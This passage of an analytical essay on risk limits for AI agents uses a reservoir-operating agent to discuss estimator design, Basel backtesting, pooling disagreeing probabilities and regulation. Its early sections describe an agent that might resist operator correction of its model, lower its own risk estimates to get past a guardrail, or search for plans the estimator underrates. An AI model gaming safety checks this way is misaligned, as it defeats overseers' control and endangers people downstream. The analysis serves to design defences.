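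The agent could then try to change the belief by altering its predictive model. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two designs. In one, the agent judges every future outcome by its current model and plans as if it will keep using that model to choose actions. It expects no gain from changing the model, so it has no reason to influence it at all. In the other, the agent foresees that it may later act on a different model. It may then try to preserve the current one, and could resist an operator who wants to correct it.

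Both results require that the reward function stays fixed and that the model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A risk limit can easily break the second condition. If a guardrail outside the agent reads the model's estimate and opens the inlet only when the estimate is low, the model also affects the water through the guardrail. An agent that plans ahead could then gain by lowering its future estimates. The guardrail therefore needs an estimator that the agent can't edit.

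The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent may otherwise seek out beliefs that the reward function misinterprets. Their results cover only the agent's incentives, not the drift toward optimism that training on reward can cause.

### Searching for the estimator's mistakes

An actor that can't change the estimator can still look for plans whose risk the estimator understates. Suppose, as in the example of the 200 plans, that each estimate is off by a random factor, usually within a factor of two. A plan with a true risk of 50% passes a 1% limit only if its estimate is at least 50 times too low, which happens for about one such plan in 120 million. An actor that checks 200 of these plans will almost certainly find none that passes, but one that checks a billion will find about eight and, if they are profitable, will propose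 one of them.

An actor that learns from the estimator's answers will need far fewer attempts to get a plan passed than one that guesses at random. If every plan that passes earns reward, training reinforces this skill.

The operator can make the search harder by limiting how many plans the agent may submit, or by hiding the numerical estimates and returning only a yes or no. A second estimator that the agent never sees offers more protection. If its errors were independent of the first estimator's, the chance of any of the eight plans also passing the second check would be less than one in ten million. But two estimators trained on the same records will probably share many mistakes. And if the agent can keep submitting plans until the second estimator approves one, it will eventually learn that estimator's mistakes too.

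### Counting the exceptions

Some errors will get past all of these measures, so an operator needs to compare the estimates with what actually happens. Banks do this under a rule that goes back to the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of 'backtesting'* (1996). The committee sets international standards for bank supervision. Supervisors count the exceptions, the days on which a bank's loss was larger than its model's 99% value-at-risk. An accurate model should produce two or three in 250 trading days. In the current version, the Basel Committee ties the count to a multiplier on the bank's capital requirement:

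| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

The Basel Committee considers a green result no reason to doubt the model, an amber result a reason for doubt but inconclusive, and a red result an almost certain sign that something is wrong. The boundaries balance the risk of punishing an accurate model against the risk of missing a bad one. By the Committee's figures, an accurate model has a 6.7% chance of exactly five exceptions, an 11% chance of leaving the green zone, and about a one in 4,000 chance of reaching the red zone. If losses exceed a model's figure on 3% of days, the model stays green 13% of the time and reaches the red zone only 22% of the time.

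The multiplier alone does not make optimism unprofitable. Suppose a bank's losses follow a normal distribution and its model halves every risk figure. The bank will have about 31 exceptions a year, far into the red zone, and its multiplier will rise from 1.5 to 2. But it will still hold a third less capital than with an accurate model, because it multiplies half the risk figure by 2 instead of the full figure by 1.5. Something else has to deter the bank, such as a supervisor who refuses to let it keep using the model.

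When the limit is one in a million, a supervisor can learn almost nothing from counting exceptions. If the true risk is one in a thousand, a thousand times the limit, there is still a 78% chance of no exceptions in 250 observations. An accurate model would need 2.5 million observations, or about 6,800 years at one per night, to produce as many exceptions on average as it would in the Basel test. Even with no exceptions, it would take 8,200 years to show with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than one in a million.

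A chatbot that gives a million replies a day could supply 2.5 million observations in less than three days, if somebody could reliably label the harmful ones. The dam operator has a further problem, because each of its exceptions is an overtopping, whereas a bank survives its exceptions. Over those 6,800 years, an agent exactly at the limit would cause two or three overtoppings, and an agent at three times the limit would cause seven or eight.

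The operator could instead test the same model at a level where exceptions are common and harmless, by counting the nights when the forecast error exceeds the model's 99th percentile. This would catch an agent that had halved its σ, but not the agent that left storms out of its model. That agent would stay in the green zone 92% of the time, even though its risk far exceeds a limit of 1% a year.

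## Whose probability should count when the parties disagree?

People can honestly disagree about a risk even after an operator removes every incentive to understate it. Suppose the reservoir agent wants to fill the reservoir high tonight, and the risk of overtopping must stay below 1%. The agent puts the risk at 0.1%, based on this season's sensor readings. The operator has longer records and puts it at 0.5%. People in the town below the dam put it at 5%, because some of them remember floods from before the records began.

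### The case for each party

The agent probably knows the most about tonight's water conditions, so an operator who replaces its estimate with a cruder one discards evidence, including any evidence of danger. But the agent may have good data and a bad model. The other parties can't easily tell whether its estimate is low because conditions are calm or because its model leaves out storms.

The operator is responsible for the dam, and it seems unfair to blame it for a decision based on an estimate it did not accept. An operator that will have to pay for a flood also has a reason to estimate the probability accurately. That reason weakens when a flood would kill people, whom no payment can help, or do more damage than the operator can pay for. An operator worth $50 million could cover only a tenth of $500 million in damage.

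The people in the town bear the harm, so they have a strong claim to a say. But a risk limit combines a judgement about values with a judgement about facts. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) point out that beliefs can be wrong in a way that tastes cannot. The town's claim is strongest for H, which defines what counts as harm, and ε, which sets how much risk of it is acceptable. Being in danger does not make anyone's estimate of P more accurate. The town's estimate might even be the lowest, if people have lived below the dam for decades without trouble.

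Using the most cautious party's estimate protects the town as long as at least one party has not underestimated the risk. But as with the committee of wise people, a larger group is more likely to include someone who predicts disaster. If a plan has a true risk of 0.3% and the estimates are as noisy as those for the 200 plans, a single estimate will exceed a 1% limit about 4% of the time. With 20 independent parties, at least one estimate will exceed the limit 57% of the time, and with 100 parties, 98.5% of the time.

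Pooling the parties' probabilities into one estimate uses what each party knows, lets independent errors partly cancel, and keeps any single party from controlling the result. But someone still has to choose how to combine the probabilities and whose to include.

An independent assessor earns nothing from the stored water and can ask everyone for their evidence. But the assessor depends on the agent for most of the data and may understand the agent's model less well than the operator does. Assessors also have their own incentives: one who is blamed for floods but gets no credit for cheap electricity will tend to give high estimates, and one who hopes for another contract from the operator may give low ones.

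### Pooling the three estimates

Four common rules give four different answers for tonight's plan:

| Rule | Pooled risk | Under a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.87% | Forbidden |
| Geometric pooling | 0.64% | Permitted |
| Median | 0.5% | Permitted |
| Maximum | 5% | Forbidden |

Geometric pooling averages the logarithms of the odds. The odds against overtopping are 999 to 1 for the agent, 199 to 1 for the operator and 19 to 1 for the town. Multiplying the three and taking the cube root gives about 156 to 1, or a probability of 0.64%.

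For rare harms, the highest estimate largely determines the average. If three parties' estimates are averaged, any party that puts the risk above 3% can block a plan under a 1% limit, whatever the other two estimate. Geometric pooling gives similar power to the lowest estimate. If the agent lowered its estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the average would barely change, but the geometric pool would fall from 0.64% to 0.14%. An estimate of zero would make the geometric pool zero. The median doesn't reflect how far apart the estimates are, so it would stay at 0.5% even if the town put the risk at 50%.

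Both kinds of averaging have principled arguments behind them. If exactly one party has the right model and each is equally likely to be that party, the ordinary average is the correct probability. Geometric pooling gives the same answer whether the parties pool before or after they learn something new, but with the ordinary average the order matters. For example, an alarm might be 100 times as likely to sound when the dam is going to overtop as when it isn't. If the alarm sounds, the parties get 42% if each updates before they take the ordinary average, and 66% if they average first and then update.

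Neither argument determines who should be in the pool or how much weight each party should get. If the operator runs four copies of the agent and counts each one, the average falls to 0.98% and the plan passes. If the agent and the operator have equal weights, the plan passes as long as the town's weight is below about 15%. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proved in 2004 that a society should average both probabilities and utilities if it wants to respect unanimous preferences when beliefs agree, but their theorem doesn't specify the weights. Gilboa and colleagues consider the result relevant to decisions a country must make as a whole, such as whether to use nuclear power.

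Pooling can also fail when everyone reports the same number. Suppose tonight's inflow will overtop a dam if both of its spillway gates are stuck, but not otherwise. Each gate is stuck on 0.5% of nights, independently of the other. Two inspectors check one gate each, and both find their gate stuck. They can't talk to each other, so each reports a 0.5% risk, the chance that the other gate is stuck too. Every rule in the table then gives 0.5%, so the plan passes even though the dam is certain to overtop.

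The example adapts an argument about balls drawn from an urn in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015). An operator who knew how the inspectors worked could infer the danger from their reports, because an inspector with a working gate would have reported zero. The inspectors could infer it too if they saw each other's figures. Mongin conjectures that in more complicated cases, people may need to exchange revised figures many times before their agreement can be trusted. It is safer for the parties to share their evidence before anyone combines their estimates.

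### The true chance, the evidence or the belief

Sharing evidence takes time, and an agent may have to act while it knows something that the operator doesn't. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes an act permissible in such cases. *Living with Uncertainty* (Zimmerman, 2008) describes a doctor, Jill, who can treat a patient's skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A would in fact be best, Jill believes that drug B would be, and the available evidence favours drug C. She ought to give A on the objective view, B on the subjective view, and C on the view that Zimmerman calls prospective. Zimmerman rejects the reply that all three answers are right, each in a different sense of "ought", because it doesn't help Jill choose the one drug she has to give.

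The example builds on one that Frank Jackson published in 1991, in which a doctor must choose among three drugs. The first is sure to give partial relief. Of the other two, one would cure the patient completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. A sensible doctor gives the first drug, knowing it is not the best one. What the doctor ought to do therefore depends on how bad each possible outcome would be, and not just on which drug is in fact best or probably best. Jackson weighs the outcomes using the agent's own probabilities, whereas Zimmerman relies on the evidence available to the agent.

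The objective view still has defenders. *What kind of perspectivism?* (Kiesewetter, 2018) discusses an example by Judith Jarvis Thomson in which Billy comes home and flips a light switch as usual. By a freak coincidence, this causes a small lightning flash next door that badly burns a neighbour. Thomson holds that Billy was obligated not to flip the switch, although he could not have known it would cause harm. T. M. Scanlon and others hold that he was permitted to flip it, though both sides can agree that he isn't to blame.

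These views differ on what the reservoir agent should do. Suppose it has detected seepage that raises the risk to 5%. The operator doesn't know about the seepage, puts the risk at 0.5% and orders a high fill.

- If the true chance decides, and it is above 1%, filling is wrong whatever anyone believes. But neither party can observe the true chance.
- If belief decides, the operator may give the order and the agent must refuse it. An agent that had carelessly dismissed the seepage would be permitted to obey.
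- If evidence decides, the agent must refuse even if it has dismissed the seepage, because the sensor reading is part of its evidence. The operator may give the order until the agent reports the reading.

The reverse case, where the operator puts the risk at 5% but the agent has evidence that lowers it to 0.1%, is harder. The fill is permissible on the agent's evidence, but the operator would see an agent break the limit. The agent could advise the operator to allow the fill. Kiesewetter argues that Zimmerman's view, which ties people's obligations to their present evidence, handles advice badly. If what the operator ought to do depended only on the evidence they already had, the agent's advice would be false when the agent gave it. But people normally treat advice from someone better informed as telling them what they ought to have been planning all along.

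The operator may also be unable to assess the agent's evidence, for example if it consists of patterns across thousands of sensor readings. The operator can then rely only on the agent's word and track record. Acting on a mistaken warning loses a night's revenue, but acting on a mistaken reassurance could flood the town. This is a good reason to let private evidence rule out a plan but not justify one, although some safe plans will be rejected.

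### When everyone agrees for different reasons

Even if everyone affected accepts a plan, it may still matter whose probability is right. Economists usually approve of a change that some people prefer and nobody opposes, which they call a Pareto improvement. But Mongin argues that such agreement has no force if people agree for conflicting reasons, and calls it spurious unanimity. In one of Mongin's examples, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some expect the bridge to sweep away their backward way of life, while others expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact.

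Here is a version for the reservoir. The operator offers farmers downstream generous compensation if they accept a high fill. The operator puts the chance of a storm at 10%, and the farmers put it at 60%. Compared with a normal fill, the gains and losses in thousands of dollars are:

| | Calm night | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | +20 | −150 |
| Farmers | −10 | +50 |
| Total | +10 | −100 |

The operator expects to gain 3, and the farmers expect to gain 26. The operator accepts the plan because it expects calm weather, while the farmers accept it because they expect a storm and a large payment. By Mongin's argument, their agreement gives a regulator no reason to approve or reject the plan, because their reasons for agreeing conflict.

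*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) offers a test that can reject such a plan. In its example, Joe and Bob bet $100 on whether a pillow's filling is natural or artificial. Joe is 90% sure it is natural, and Bob is 90% sure it is artificial. They have to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner pays $50 to replace it. Each expects to gain $35, but together they are certain to lose $50. If Joe's probabilities are right, Bob's expected loss is $85.

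Their criterion applies a single probability to everyone's outcomes, and repeats this for each party's belief and every weighted average of those beliefs. A plan is worse than the alternative if it does worse under all of these probabilities. The high fill fails this test because its expected total is −1 if the chance of a storm is 10%, −56 if it is 60%, and negative for every value in between. A regulator can therefore reject the plan without deciding who is right about the weather.

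The test is often inconclusive. If the operator put the chance of a storm at 5%, the plan would have an expected total of +4.5 under the operator's belief but would still be a loss under the farmers'. In such cases, Brunnermeier and colleagues recommend that planners avoid intervening in the market. For a dangerous plan, that would mean letting it go ahead just when the parties disagree about whether it does more harm than good. The test also assumes that the planner is sure some of the parties' beliefs are distorted, and it can miss an error that they all share.

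Gilboa and colleagues instead ask whether the parties could still agree if they held the same beliefs about the facts. Under their no-betting criterion, one option dominates another only if everyone involved prefers it and would still prefer it under some single shared probability. The operator gains from the high fill only if the chance of a storm is below 11.8%, and the farmers gain only if it is above 16.7%. No single probability satisfies both conditions, so the high fill doesn't dominate a normal fill. The normal fill doesn't dominate either, because both parties prefer the high fill.

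If the operator gained 40 on a calm night instead of 20, the plan would pass, because both parties would expect to gain 2 at a storm chance of 20%. Neither party has to believe that the chance is 20%. Gilboa and colleagues allow even probabilities outside the range of the parties' beliefs, because if some of the parties must be wrong, all of them may be. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) addresses the same concern by studying how a planner should choose among conflicting beliefs when any of them may be misspecified.

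The regulator needs to know only the payoffs to apply the no-betting test, so an agent can't pass it by reporting a lower risk. But the test was designed for parties who each hold a single probability. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that it may be too narrow for parties who don't. The test also applies only to plans that everyone involved wants, and the town that puts the risk of overtopping at 5% may refuse.

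A regulator can't escape these problems by respecting every unanimous preference. Mongin describes a theorem about a planner who maximises expected utility and always follows unanimous strict preferences. When people differ enough in both beliefs and values, the planner must adopt either one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. A regulator who always follows unanimity can therefore end up using only one party's estimate of the risk.

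### When developers disagree with their regulator

A developer and its regulator can disagree in the same way, when the developer wants to release an AI system that the regulator considers too dangerous. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that is more optimistic than society about the harm its system will do to others, and a regulator that doesn't know how optimistic the developer is.

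Economists often recommend taxing a harm so that whoever causes it bears the cost. Suppose a system is worth $100 million to its users, and the regulator expects it to do $150 million of damage while the developer expects $30 million. If the developer must pay for whatever damage occurs, it expects a net gain of $70 million and releases the system. Liability would work if the two agreed about the risk, but here the developer underestimates what it will owe.

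A charge of $150 million, fixed in advance, would stop the release. Getting the right amount of testing is harder. In the model, the developer can first try the system on a limited number of users, which may reveal how harmful it is but also exposes others to harm. The best number of test users depends on Λ, the ratio of the expected later benefit of acting on the results to the expected net harm per test user now. An optimistic developer expects good results, so its Λ is too high even if taxes make it pay for the expected harm. In one plausible setting of the model, a developer whose Λ is twice the regulator's wants four times as many test users.

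A tax could correct this if the regulator knew each developer's belief. But optimists would pay more, so developers would pretend to be pessimists. Charging every developer the same tax per user leaves some testing on too many people and others on too few.

In the revised version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) prove that a rule in two stages does better:

1. If the regulator expects the benefits to exceed the harm, it allows full release. Otherwise it allows a test and caps the number of users at the level it considers best.
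2. After the test, the regulator updates its estimate and either approves the system or orders its withdrawal.

The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and so wants to test up to the cap. Guerreiro and colleagues add that a tax could have the same effect as this rule if it took all the revenue of any developer that broke the rule. They compare the testing stage to Anthropic's release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which the company itself chose to restrict.

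The model measures welfare by the planner's beliefs, so it assumes, rather than shows, that the regulator's probability is the right one. If the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the rule can keep a useful system off the market. Guerreiro and colleagues say that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two mostly agree. Testing helps only if the harm is common enough to show up in a small trial. If a release can't be reversed, the rule reduces to a single decision based on what the regulator believes at the time.

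### How nuclear regulators divide the work

For decades, nuclear regulators have used a compromise between the operator's estimate and an independent one. In the United States, the company that runs a reactor calculates the risk with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could damage the core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews the company's work against published standards and keeps its own simplified models for comparison. People who live nearby can request a hearing and contest the analysis, but their own estimates don't enter the calculation.

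Because many of the failure rates are uncertain, the calculation produces a distribution of possible risks, and the rules have to specify which point on it to compare with the limit. In its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, the Commission chose the mean. It also used means in Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, to judge proposed changes to a plant. A change could raise the annual chance of core damage by at most one in 100,000, provided that the total stayed below one in 10,000.

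The choice between the median, the mean and the 95th percentile matters when the uncertainty is wide. Take a plant whose median risk of core damage is one in 20,000 a year, with a 95th percentile ten times higher. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the mean is about one in 7,500. The plant would meet a goal of one in 10,000 if judged by its median, but not if judged by its mean or 95th percentile. If further study left the median unchanged but lowered the 95th percentile to three times the median, the mean would fall to about one in 16,000 and would meet the goal. Unlike a limit on the median, a limit on the mean can give the company a reason to reduce its uncertainty.

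Estimates of earthquake hazards raised the same problem as the three estimates for the reservoir. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the industry's Electric Power Research Institute separately estimated these hazards for plants in the central and eastern United States. Their means differed far more than their medians. In the Livermore study, one of the five experts on ground motion strongly affected the mean. The Commission's 1997 guide on earthquake hazards relied on the median, and a 2007 guide used the mean. Also in 1997, a committee of specialists recommended that experts examine the same data and challenge each other's models before anyone combined their views, a precaution that Mongin's urn example also supports.

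An AI agent fits this arrangement less well than a reactor does. A reactor's design changes slowly, so a review can take months or years, whereas a learning agent may revise its model every night. A regulator could approve the agent's estimation method, fix in advance which percentile counts, and require a new review whenever the estimates move by more than a set amount. The Commission has also never relied on the calculated risk alone. It requires several independent barriers between the fuel and the public even where the calculation suggests fewer would be enough, because it may be wrong.
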